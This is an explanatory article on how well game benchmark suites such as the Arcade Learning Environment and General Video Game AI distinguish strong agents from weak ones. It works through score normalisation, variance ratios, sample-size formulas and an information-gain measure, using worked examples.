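# Do game benchmark suites tell strong agents from weak ones? Measuring discrimination and diversity with information theory and score spread

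## Game suites, agents and the table of scores

A game benchmark suite is a fixed collection of games on which researchers test every agent they want to compare. An agent is any program that plays the games, such as a search algorithm that looks ahead through possible moves, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a neural network has learned from practice, or a language model with its tools. The agents play each game many times, and the researchers turn the results into a ranking. How useful the ranking is depends on the games. Every agent gets the same score on some games, some pairs of games provide the same information, and choosing different games can change which agent ranks first.

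Researchers test agents on many games to discourage tuning. A researcher who works on a single game can build knowledge of that game into the agent, which raises its score without making it better at anything else. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, describe this happening in the Simulated Car Racing Competition, where entries got faster over more than five years but relied on more and more engineering specific to that game. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, asked for test problems that are varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party so that the experimenters' preferences do not shape the test. Old commercial video games easily meet the last condition, since their designers were trying to entertain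 people.

### Two suites: ALE and GVGAI

Most of the measurements of how well games separate agents come from two suites, and most of them date from before 2025.

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a program, called an agent, play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent receives the screen as a 160-by-210-pixel image and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their first agents on five games and then tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 eligible games. Separating the two sets was useful because it showed that DISCO, a method that detects objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five training games but much worse on the unseen ones.

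Later researchers settled on 49 and then 57 games, and mostly stopped separating the games used for tuning from those used for evaluation. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that papers now usually report results on the same set of games that researchers used to tune their methods. An Atari suite therefore still discourages tuning to one game, but it does much less to discourage tuning to the whole suite.

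Most Atari agents are learned policies. The best known is DQN (Deep Q-Network, 2015), a neural network that estimates from the screen how much future reward each action will bring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) followed a set-up in which one algorithm, with the same settings throughout, learns each game separately for 200 million screen frames. "DQN" in a table of Atari results therefore refers to a learning method, not one trained network that plays every game. According to Castro, many researchers now regard ALE as saturated, meaning that further gains are hard to get, yet it remains one of the most used benchmarks. In October 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) still tested a new agent on ten ALE games, chosen because progress on them had been slow.

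General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a competition that began in 2014, is stricter about tuning. The organisers prepare new games for every contest and keep them secret until the entries are in. The games are small, two-dimensional and written in a text language called VGDL (Video Game Description Language). A VGDL file lists the objects in the game, what happens when two of them collide (including any points scored), and the conditions that end play. By 2018 the collection held 120 single-player and 60 two-player games.

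GVGAI's main agents are planners. Each gets a forward model, a simulator that lets it copy the current game state, try an action on the copy and see a possible next state. Each agent has 40 milliseconds to choose a move. YOLOBOT, which won four of the eight single-player planning contests held from 2014 to 2018, used one search method in games with chance elements and another in games without them.

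Each play of a GVGAI game produces a win or a loss and a score. For each game, the organisers ranked the agents by win rate, then by score, then by length of play. The top ten received 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 competition points, and the agent with the highest total across all games won the competition. The size of an agent's lead on a game doesn't affect its competition points, whereas in the usual Atari averages a very large lead on one game can outweigh the results on all the others.

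### The score table

Researchers collect the results in a score table, with one row per agent and one column per game. Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018) published the largest one for GVGAI in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*. They ran 27 agents on 108 games and recorded 3,990,760 plays, about 1,369 for each pairing of agent and game. In a small invented example, three agents play four games. Each cell is an average over many plays, and two extra rows give the scores of random button-pressing and of a human player.

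| | Maze | Shooter | Cavern | Duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1,300 | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1,000 | 22 | 0 | −8 |
| Agent C | 700 | 190 | 0 | −2 |
| Random play | 200 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Human player | 1,200 | 30 | 4,000 | 10 |

Averaging the raw points across each row gives about 332 for A, 254 for B and 222 for C. That order is simply the order on Maze, because Maze hands out points by the hundred and the other games do not. The standard remedy is to put every game on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100:

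normalised score = 100 × (x − random) / (human − random)

Here x is the agent's raw score. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this formula in 2015, and *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses it unchanged. In the 2015 paper, random play scores 1.7 on Breakout, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score is 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game of long exploration and rare rewards, DQN scored 0 and its normalised score is 0%.

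The formula gives the following percentages for the invented table, with an aggregate score (one number per agent for the whole suite) computed in two ways.

| | Maze | Shooter | Cavern | Duel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 110 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Agent B | 80 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Agent C | 50 | 900 | 0 | 60 | 252.5 | 55 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of games. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of games is even. From the same twelve results, the raw averages ranked the agents A, B, C, while the normalised mean ranks them C, A, B and the median ranks them A, C, B.

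Agent C ranks first on the mean because of its score on Shooter, and the same effect occurs in real tables. Over 49 Atari games, DQN's mean was 241.1% and its median, the score on Fishing Derby, was 93.5%. Video Pinball raised the mean substantially. The human scored only about 1,040 points more than random play on that game, while DQN scored 26,427 more than random play, giving it a normalised score of 2,539%. Without Video Pinball, the mean would fall to about 193%. Normalisation does not change the order of the agents on any single game, but it determines how much each game weighs in the mean, and it gives a large weight to games on which the human barely beat random play.

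The choice of human reference score can therefore change an agent's result considerably. On Beam Rider, van Hasselt and colleagues used a human score of 5,774.7, while Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter list 16,926.5 in *Atari-5* (2022). DQN's score of 6,845.93 is 120% of human performance by the first figure and 39% by the second. "Human" here refers to the one games tester that DQN's developers employed, as Castro points out, and 100% is far from the top of the scale. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calculates that human world records average 123,000% on this scale, compared with 11,236% for LBC, a strong learned agent.

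The median resists outliers but ignores most of the results away from the middle. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compares the agent of that name with MuZero, an earlier system that plans with a learned model of the game. MuZero had the higher mean (5,662% against 4,766%) and the higher median (2,382% against 1,933%). Yet it beat the human reference on only 51 of 57 games and did no better than random play on Venture, while Agent57 beat the reference on all 57. To reflect these failures, the paper also reports a capped mean, which counts scores above 100% as 100% and scores below 0% as 0%. Agent57 scored 100 on it and MuZero 89.9. Current papers often also report the interquartile mean, which *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the mean of the middle half of the data. It uses more of the results than the median does, but it too leaves out the failures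 at the bottom.

### Three questions about a game

It is easy to run together three things one might want from a game or a suite.

A game discriminates between agents if its scores separate them. Cavern does not separate these three agents, because they all get the floor, the lowest score the game allows. Maze may separate them, provided the scores do not vary so much from play to play that the averages can't be told apart. Discrimination depends on the agents as well as the game, so adding a fourth agent that could explore caverns would make Cavern informative.

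A game can separate agents clearly without ranking them in the right order. A game in which C always beat B and B always beat A could separate the three as cleanly as Maze does, but in the reverse order. Judging which order is right requires a standard from outside the game, such as the ranking over the whole suite or an estimate of each agent's general ability. Stephenson and colleagues say their measure is meant to identify games that produce different results for different agents. They contrast it with item response theory, a method from educational testing used to assess how well a problem measures an agent's performance.

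No calculation on the score table can show whether the games together represent the abilities of interest, because the table contains only the games that somebody chose to include. Stephenson and colleagues therefore call the search for games that identify the best algorithm "somewhat ill posed". The hundred or so GVGAI games are a small part of all possible games and may not be a fair sample. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011), which proposed sampling test games from a description language, argues that impossible and trivial games do not affect the ranking, because every agent fails the first kind and every minimally competent agent solves the second. That seems right, but it does not address the more worrying case of a game that separates agents very well on a skill nobody cares about. Schaul and colleagues accept that any restriction of the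 set of test environments introduces a bias.

### Measuring information and agreement

Researchers use two quantities from information theory to answer the first question numerically. One is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. When n possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n. For example, if an observer knows that one of three agents is playing but has no idea which, the observer's uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

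Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing a result reduces that uncertainty. Suppose agent A always wins a game and B and C always lose it. One time in three, the observer sees a win, knows that A is playing, and has 0 bits of uncertainty left. Two times in three, the observer sees a loss, and B and C remain equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so the game provides 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. Cavern provides 0 bits, while a game in which each agent always got its own distinct score would provide the full 1.585.

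Suppose instead that A always wins, B wins half the time and C never wins. All three win rates now differ, but a single play supplies only 0.667 bits. After a win, A is twice as likely as B, and after a loss, C is twice as likely as B, so 0.918 bits of uncertainty remain either way. The variation in B's results removes more information than the third distinct win rate adds. Mutual information also ignores which agents are stronger, so a game that A always lost and B and C always won would still supply 0.918 bits.

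Kendall's tau is the usual tool for comparing two rankings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) counts the pairs of agents that the rankings put in opposite orders and divides by the total number of pairs, which is m(m − 1)/2 for m agents. Tau is 1 minus twice that fraction, so identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. In the invented table, Maze ranks the agents A, B, C and Duel ranks them A, C, B. They disagree only on the order of B and C, which is one of the three pairs, so tau is 1 − 2 × 1/3 = 0.33. Shooter ranks them C, A, B, which disagrees with Maze on two pairs, so tau for Shooter and Maze is −0.33.

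A tau of 0.33 from three agents is much weaker evidence of agreement than the same tau from the 27 agents in the GVGAI table. With three agents, tau has only four possible values, and swapping one pair changes it by 0.67. With 27 agents there are 351 pairs, so one swap changes tau by less than 0.006.

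## Spread and noise in the scores of a single game

A game separates two agents when the gap between their average scores is large compared with how much each agent's score varies between plays. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate this with averages of 0.49 and 0.50 on one game and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. Sorting the averages into bins 0.01 wide would make both games appear to separate the agents perfectly. If the agents played again, however, their ranking could easily reverse on the first game but almost certainly not on the second.

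Two variances allow an exact comparison of spread and noise. The between-agent variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance between each agent's average score and the mean of those averages. The within-agent variance measures noise. It is the average squared distance between the score of a single play and the average score of the agent that played it.

variance ratio = between-agent variance / within-agent variance

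If the averages above are win rates, each play counts as 1 or 0, and an agent that wins with probability p has a within-agent variance of p(1 − p). For the first pair, the between-agent variance is 0.005² = 0.000025 and the within-agent variance is about 0.25, so the ratio is 0.0001. For the second pair, the variances are 0.16 and 0.09, so the ratio is 1.78.

Some researchers prefer the intraclass correlation, which is the between-agent share of the total variance. It is 0.64 for the second pair. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) instead applies the term to one agent's results on many tasks, where a high value means that the tasks differ in difficulty.

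Averaging over n plays divides the within-agent variance by n, which gives a measure of how far to trust the averages:

reliability = between-agent variance / (between-agent variance + within-agent variance / n)

With 1,369 plays each, the mean number in the GVGAI score table, the reliability is only 0.12 for the first pair but above 0.999 for the second.

Equally good agents also get different average scores, so a short test exaggerates the spread. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six coding agents, with three runs per agent, in six set-ups that each combined a language model with the service that ran it. In four of the set-ups, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between one agent's best and worst runs. Six identical agents would produce a ratio of about 0.9 by chance.

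The best evidence that the ratio of signal to noise matters more than either quantity alone comes from language models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked which benchmarks rank small models in the same order as large models trained on the same data. They measured signal as the largest gap between two models' scores, and noise as the variation in one model's score late in its training, both divided by the mean score. The ratio predicted which benchmarks would preserve the order, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither quantity alone did.

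### How many plays are enough

A standard formula gives the number of plays each of two agents needs:

n ≈ 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / gap²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two agents' within-agent variances. The constant 7.85, which is (1.96 + 0.84)², gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting one between equal agents.

| Win rates of the two agents | Plays needed by each |
|---|---|
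| 0.49 and 0.50 | 39,000 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 390 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 21 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 7 |

The formula gives 3 for the last row, but it is unreliable for such small numbers, so the 7 comes from an exact count of the possible outcomes. Halving the gap between two agents' win rates roughly quadruples the number of plays needed to separate them. Even the nearly four million plays in the GVGAI table can reliably separate two agents with win rates near one half only if those rates differ by about 5 percentage points or more.

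The formula also works for scores. If each agent's score on Maze in the invented table had a standard deviation of 600 points, A and B, which are 300 points apart, would need 63 plays each. A and C, which are 600 points apart, would need 16 each.

Larger agent pools need a stricter test. If 27 agents were equally good, testing all 351 pairs at a 5% error rate would produce about 18 false differences on a single game. When Bellemare and colleagues compared the first ALE agents, they tested each pair on each game at a 99% confidence level and counted the games on which one agent was significantly better.

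What counts as noise depends on the claim. A thousand plays by one trained network measure that network's performance precisely, but they don't show how well a second network trained by the same method would play. A claim about DQN as a learning method therefore needs several training runs, and n in the formula must be the number of those runs. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar divide among language-model agents. Existing benchmarks ranked complete systems (a model plus the software that lets it act) with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but reliability for the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because changing the software changed which model did best.

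Recent agents' scores vary enough between runs for this to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of their results, the formula gives 9 full runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that comparing two methods for improving an agent takes 6 runs of each if they differ by 6.6 points, and 152 if they differ by 1.2.

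These numbers assume that the averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but agents' results often split into successes and early failures. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that repeating a run changed whether the agent finished at all in 42% of the set-ups they tried. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment that compared two batches of five runs from the same learning program and found a "significant" difference between them. A calculated number of plays is therefore best treated as a minimum.

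### Floors, ceilings and foregone results

No number of plays will help if the agents' true averages coincide, and they often do at the ends of a game's scoring range.

Scores in exploration games tend to cluster near the bottom of the scale. *SLM Lab* (2019) reports an average of −0.89 for random play on Adventure and averages between −0.94 and −0.30 for five trained agents. In *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (2024), four agents average 3, 12, 31 and 23 points on Venture, where the human reference is 1,188. Each agent's margin of error equals its average. If the margins are standard errors, this happens when one training run in five scores something and the other four score nothing, so the differences between these averages mean very little.

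On Pitfall!, the agents' scores cluster just below 0, while random play gets −229. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that random exploration in this game is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so many simple agents learn to stay put. They beat random play, but their scores are too close together to separate strong agents from weak ones.

Exploration games are worth keeping in a suite even when agents all score too low on them to be told apart, because an agent that explores better can score higher, as Agent57 did on Venture. *Atari-5*, which predicts results on the full suite from five games, handles exploration games badly and advises researchers who care about exploration to test them individually.

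A cap on a game's score narrows the spread between agents only once they score near it. A player can win Pong by at most 21 points, and four of the five agents in the *SLM Lab* table score between 19.3 and 20.6, while the fifth scores 18.5. Boxing is capped at 100, but the same agents' scores range from 1 to 97.

Scores near a limit are also less noisy. By the formula, it takes about 780 plays per agent to tell a win rate of 0.99 from one of 1.00, compared with 39,000 to tell 0.49 from 0.50. If every agent always gets the same score, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined, so a program that ranks games by this ratio has to handle that case separately.

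Variance has a weakness as a measure of spread, because a single outlier can dominate it. On Freeway, four of the *SLM Lab* agents score between 24 and 32, and one scores 0 and accounts for about three quarters of the between-agent variance. The game separates the agent that never learned to cross the road from the others, but it separates the others from each other much less.

In GVGAI, the most common reason for lost spread is that outcomes are predictable. Most agents win a given game nearly every time or lose it nearly every time, and on some games almost all agents get the same result. A second measure, such as score, can still distinguish agents on such a game. Every agent loses Invest, either by overspending or by running out of time, so win rates can't separate them, but their scores vary so widely that Stephenson and colleagues rank it first of the 108 games on information gain from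 score alone.

### Strong agents against weak ones

Game designers can use the same comparison to judge the game. In *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles* (2015), Nielsen, Barros and colleagues proposed that strong algorithms beat weak ones by more on well-designed games than on poorly designed ones. They wanted a program to invent games in VGDL, the language of the GVGAI games, and needed a way to score the results.

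They used seven agents. Explorer remembers where it has been and prefers new places. MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search) samples possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A genetic algorithm evolves sequences of actions, and two simpler agents look one step ahead. The last two move at random and do nothing. The agents played 18 human-designed games, mostly versions of arcade classics such as Pac-Man and Frogger, along with 146 "mutated" copies with randomly altered rules for collisions and 65 games generated at random. Their win rates were:

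| Agent | Designed | Mutated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 45% | 31% | 26% |
| MCTS | 25% | 15% | 28% |
| Genetic algorithm | 15% | 13% | 25% |
| One step, using score | 8% | 10% | 22% |
| One step, using positions | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Random moves | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| No moves | 6% | 10% | 18% |

Explorer's lead over the agent that does nothing shrinks from 39.1 points on designed games to 21.0 on mutated and 7.2 on random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the researchers wrote Explorer specifically for GVGAI's arcade games, so part of its lead on the designed set may reflect that fit. MCTS, a general method, leads by 19.3, 5.5 and 9.2 points, so its lead is smaller on mutated games than on random ones. Scores support the hypothesis better, with MCTS leading by 0.36, 0.30 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had also dropped two of the original 20 designed games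 as monotonous, because the agents' scores were similar or only one agent could score. That removed low-spread games from the set they expected to have high spread, though two games are unlikely to account for the whole result.

Later that year, in *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, the same researchers turned the idea into a formula. They tested six agents, ten plays each, on 13 designed games, 130 mutated ones and 400 random ones. They left out puzzle games that no agent played well. The strongest agent was a new one, DeepSearch, which follows a few opening moves deep into the future. They then scored each game by the relative difference between DeepSearch and the agent that does nothing:

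relative difference = |a − b| / max(a, b)

They calculated this once for average scores and once for win rates, and gave the two equal weight. Twelve of the 13 designed games got full marks. The exception, Dig Dug, got half marks because DeepSearch never won it. Only 23 of the 130 mutated games and 4 of the 400 random games got full marks.

The measure was much less useful as a target. The researchers added penalties for games that an agent could win almost at once or could never lose, then evolved 54 games to score well. Of these, 46 got perfect or near-perfect scores, but none was of reasonably high quality compared with the human-designed games. In several, the player's actions hardly affected the result, a fault that should have lowered the game's score.

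Nielsen and colleagues blame the small number of plays, six per agent. The formula makes this worse because it ignores noise. If the idle agent never wins, the relative difference in win rates is 1 whether DeepSearch wins all six plays or only one. If both agents win a game 5% of the time by luck, then in about one test in five DeepSearch will win at least once and the idle agent will not, and the game will get the maximum score for win rate. An evolutionary search tries many games and keeps those with the highest scores, so it collects these lucky cases. Even with ten plays, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about ±30 points, as *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, notes. A hundred plays reduce it to about ±10.

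### A spread score from outside games

Researchers who test language models now measure spread in a similar way. In January 2026, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, compared 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge using 11 models from four families. Their Discriminability Score for a benchmark is:

DS = (standard deviation of the models' scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 0.02 apart)

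The first part measures relative spread, and the second lowers the result when many models are practically tied. Qian and colleagues regard a DS above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as minimal. Three sets of competition mathematics problems had the highest DS: OmniMath (0.79), OlympiadBench (0.76) and AIME 2024 (0.74). MATH-500, an easier set on which the models scored from 49% to 87%, had a DS of 0.16, and the science questions of ARC had 0.11.

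Dividing by the mean favours hard tests. The models' scores on ARC run from 56% to 95%, a range of 39 points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, they run from 9% to 40%, only 31 points, but its DS is 0.34, three times ARC's. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones would raise ARC's DS considerably without changing the gaps between the models. The problem is worse for game scores, because many games have no natural zero. In the invented table, the three agents average −3 on Duel, which would make the DS negative.

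The DS also has no term for noise. It uses the same cut-off of 0.02 for every benchmark, however few questions the benchmark has. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and any two models that are not exactly tied count as different. The DS is a reasonable first filter for percentage scores, but a game suite needs the variance ratio, which doesn't change when scores are shifted or rescaled.

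### Finding the best agent with few plays

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know which agent is best at each game, for instance to build a combined agent that picks a specialist for every game. Testing every agent equally often on every game then wastes time. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) treats the task as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each game is a bandit, each agent is one of its arms, and each play is a pull that takes time.

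RCP (Regret Change Potential) puts a confidence interval around every agent's win rate on every game. For the current leader on a game, it calculates how far the true win rate could lie below the measured one. For every other agent, it calculates how far the top of the interval lies above the leader's measured win rate. RCP then gives the next play to the agent-game pair with the largest value.

Suppose the leader has won 30 of 50 plays, or 60%, and a rival has won 5 of 10. The leader's 95% interval extends down to 46%, 14 points below its measured win rate. The rival's interval extends up to 76%, 16 points above the leader's measured win rate, so the rival plays next. An agent that has lost all ten of its plays has an upper limit of 28%, so it can wait.

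Stephenson and colleagues tested RCP on recorded plays from GVGAI and from Ludii, a collection of more than 1,000 board and puzzle games. They measured simple regret, the average difference in win rate between the best agent for a game and the one the method picked. After one starting play per pairing, each method had 50,000 plays to allocate, or about 17 for each pairing in GVGAI. Averaged over the whole run, RCP's regret on GVGAI was 64.5% lower than with equal allocation and 35.7% lower than with the best earlier method. On Ludii, the reductions were 55.7% and 35.5%.

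Much of RCP's advantage comes from not trying to break ties. Several agents share first place on 26 of the 108 GVGAI games and on 370 of the 1,085 Ludii games tested, and some earlier methods use many plays to look for a single winner among near-equals. The advantage is smaller when the aim is to name the exact best agent. On that measure, RCP made only 10.4% fewer errors on GVGAI than the best earlier method, and a variant that gave every game the same number of plays did better.

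RCP has a small risk of permanently ruling out the best agent after a few unlucky losses, because an agent's interval changes only when that agent plays. RCP's results are also a poor basis for measuring a game's spread, since the agents it rules out early have averages from only a few plays.

### Spread has no direction

Variance squares the distances between averages, and the relative difference takes an absolute value, so neither measure shows which agent scored higher. A game on which the idle agent beat DeepSearch in every play would be rated the same as one on which DeepSearch always won. Milder reversals do occur, as in the first 2015 study, where random moves earned a higher average score on Aliens, a version of Space Invaders, than looking one step ahead did.

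Qian and colleagues counted reversals, which are questions that a larger model got wrong and a smaller model from the same family got right. They converted the counts to a scale on which 1 means no reversals. ARC, with the lowest DS of the 15 benchmarks, scored 0.87, while SuperGPQA, with three times the DS, scored 0.43. AIME 2024 did well on both measures, but Qian and colleagues found that few other benchmarks did.

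## Information gain: how much one game reveals about which agent is playing

A game can have a high variance ratio and still distinguish few agents. If one agent always scores far above 26 others that all score the same, the ratio reaches its maximum, but the results cannot separate the 26. Identifying one agent among 27 takes 4.75 bits, and a result from this game provides only 0.23 bits. A game that divides the same agents into two nearly equal groups provides about 1 bit.

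These figures are easy to calculate because the groups' results never overlap. Real scores overlap because a weak agent sometimes outscores a strong one. Stephenson and colleagues designed their measure for such noisy scores, posting it in 2018 and presenting it at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation in 2020. A game's information gain is their estimate of the mutual information between its results and the identity of the agent playing.

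### From average scores to bits

Stephenson and colleagues reject the obvious approach, which is to sort the agents' averages into bins and calculate the mutual information from the number of agents in each bin. They give two reasons. First, if the bins are narrow, 27 agents with slightly different averages all land in separate bins, and the game gets the full 4.75 bits. Nearly every game would then score close to the maximum, so the measure could not rank them. Second, binning ignores noise, which is why averages of 0.49 and 0.50 looked as distinct as 0.1 and 0.9 in the earlier example. The result also depends on where the bin edges fall. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 separates 0.494 from 0.496 but puts 0.496 and 0.504 in the same bin, even though they are further apart.

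Their alternative treats each agent's results on a game as a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, centred on the agent's average μ and with the agent's standard deviation σ. Take a result exactly equal to agent 1's average. The measure scores agent 2 as an explanation of that result with a weight:

weight of agent 2 = exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁ + σ₂)²)) / (σ₁ + σ₂)

The weight is small when the two averages lie far apart compared with the noise. The division by σ₁ + σ₂ is there because a wide bell curve is also a low one, so any particular value is less likely under it. (The usual factor of √2π cancels in the next step.)

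Dividing agent 2's weight by the total weight of all the agents, agent 1 included, gives p(agent 2 | agent 1), the probability that agent 2 is playing when the result equals agent 1's average. Repeating this for every pair fills a confusion matrix. Each row stands for the agent whose average the observer sees, each column for an agent that might have produced it, and each row adds up to 1. The entropy of a row is the uncertainty that remains after seeing that result. With n agents, all equally likely at the start:

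information gain = log₂ n − average entropy of the rows

Suppose three agents average 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a game, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then σ₁ + σ₂ is 0.2 for every pair. Compared with the correct agent, a neighbour 0.4 away has a relative weight of exp(−2) = 0.135, and an agent 0.8 away has exp(−8) = 0.0003. The matrix is:

| Result seen | Low agent | Middle agent | High agent | Row entropy (bits) |
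|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.53 |

The average row entropy is 0.67 bits, so the gain is 1.585 − 0.67 = 0.91 bits. If the standard deviation is 0.4 instead, each row has almost equal probabilities and the gain drops to 0.02 bits, even though the averages are the same.

The formula uses the noise of a single play. Averaging 16 plays would reduce a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.1 and raise the gain from 0.02 to 0.91. Single-play noise makes sense here because the mean of 1,369 plays is 37 times less noisy than one play, and using the noise of that mean would put a great many games near the maximum again, much as binning does.

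As with the variance ratio, shifting or rescaling a game's scores doesn't change the information gain, so no human reference score is needed. Reversing the order of the agents also leaves the gain at 0.91 bits, whereas it would flip the sign of IRT discrimination, the slope in item response theory.

### What 27 agents revealed about 108 games

Stephenson and colleagues recorded nearly four million plays to get an average and a standard deviation for every pairing of agent and game. Of the 108 games, 102 were the whole GVGAI collection at the time, and the other six came from a separate project on deceptive games, whose rewards lead agents away from good play. The agents played under the competition's time limit, with at most 2,000 moves per play. The plays ran on 243 processor cores.

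*General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (Anderson, 2020), a thesis by one of the co-authors, explains how the team chose the 27 agents, about half of those submitted to the competition. The team picked agents that had done well in past contests and whose algorithms were not already in the pool. It left out older versions of the same agent and many agents that could not finish runs on all the games. Some of the chosen agents still crashed occasionally because the GVGAI software had changed since they were written. The team discarded those plays, so some averages are based on fewer plays than others.

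Every game has one gain for win rate and another for score. For a combined gain, Stephenson and colleagues treat the two as if they were separate games and add up the squared gaps inside the exponential. These games came out on top, with gains in bits:

| Rank | Win rate | Score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeway, 1.17 | Invest, 1.62 | Freeway, 1.89 |
| 2 | Labyrinth, 1.10 | Intersection, 1.14 | Invest, 1.62 |
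| 3 | Tercio, 1.10 | Freeway, 1.14 | Intersection, 1.59 |
| 4 | Labyrinthdual, 1.09 | Tercio, 1.10 | Chopper, 1.49 |
| 5 | Ice and Fire, 1.07 | Watergame, 0.89 | Tercio, 1.45 |

By tenth place, the gain falls to 0.88 bits using win rate, 0.73 using score and 1.29 using both. Freeway's 1.89 bits are 40% of the maximum, or roughly what an observer would learn by narrowing 27 equally likely agents down to seven.

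Invest is one of the six deceptive games. The agent collects gold coins worth a point each and can give points to three bankers, who return more later. One takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps, another takes 7 and returns 15 after 60, and the third takes 5 and returns 10 after 90. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead finds the loss of points but not the later return. Every agent loses the game, so win rates give 0 bits of information about which agent is playing. The information gain from scores is high, which requires that the agents score differently from each other and that each agent's scores are fairly similar from play to play. A wide range of scores would not be enough, because luck can also produce one.

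In GVGAI's Freeway, unlike in Invest, the win or loss and the score measure partly different things. The agent crosses a busy road to reach a flag, gaining 10 points per flag and losing 5 points and one of its five lives whenever a vehicle hits it. It wins if it has a life left when time runs out. An agent can therefore win without reaching any flags, while its score shows how much crossing it did. The information gain from both results together is well above the gain from either alone, but below the sum of the two gains, 2.31.

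Some of the combined gains are too high. In the puzzle Tercio, for example, the agent pushes a tree into a hole, which earns one point and wins the game. The score therefore contains exactly the same information as the result, and the two single gains agree to eight decimal places. The combined gain should also be 1.10 bits, but the published value is 1.45 because the calculation counts one observation as two independent ones. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that win rate and score on the same game may not be independent, and suggest the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlation, as a more faithful but more complex alternative. They also report that win rate and score correlate perfectly on 13 of the games, so the problem affects other games too. It is hard to say how much of Freeway's 1.89 bits comes from the same double counting.

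In Painter, the agent must turn all the tiles one colour in as few steps as possible, but it earns points every time it changes a tile. Agents that win quickly often score less, and win rate and score have a correlation of −0.90 across the agents. Information gain calculated from these scores would be just as large if the better agents had the higher scores, so it doesn't indicate which agents are better.

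### Testing the assumptions

The formula adds standard deviations where the usual rule adds variances. The score difference between one play by agent 1 and one play by agent 2 has a variance of σ₁² + σ₂², so its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is smaller than σ₁ + σ₂ unless one of them is zero. The paper calls σ a variance, which leaves some doubt about what the program used, but an example in Anderson's thesis shows that it added standard deviations. In the example, two agents average 60 and 15 on one game, both with a standard deviation of 10, and 30 and 15 on another, both with a standard deviation of 5. Anderson reports gains of 0.620 and 0.197 bits, respectively. Adding standard deviations reproduces both numbers, while adding variances would give about 0.95 and 0.55.

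In the three-agent example, adding variances would raise the gain from 0.91 to 1.41 bits. The exact mutual information for one play from those three bell curves is about 1.5 bits, so the published formula's result is much too low. The formula overstates the noise by 41% when two agents are equally noisy and not at all when one of them always gets the same result, which favours games on which some agents are perfectly consistent. If it overstated the noise equally everywhere, the order of the games might hardly change.

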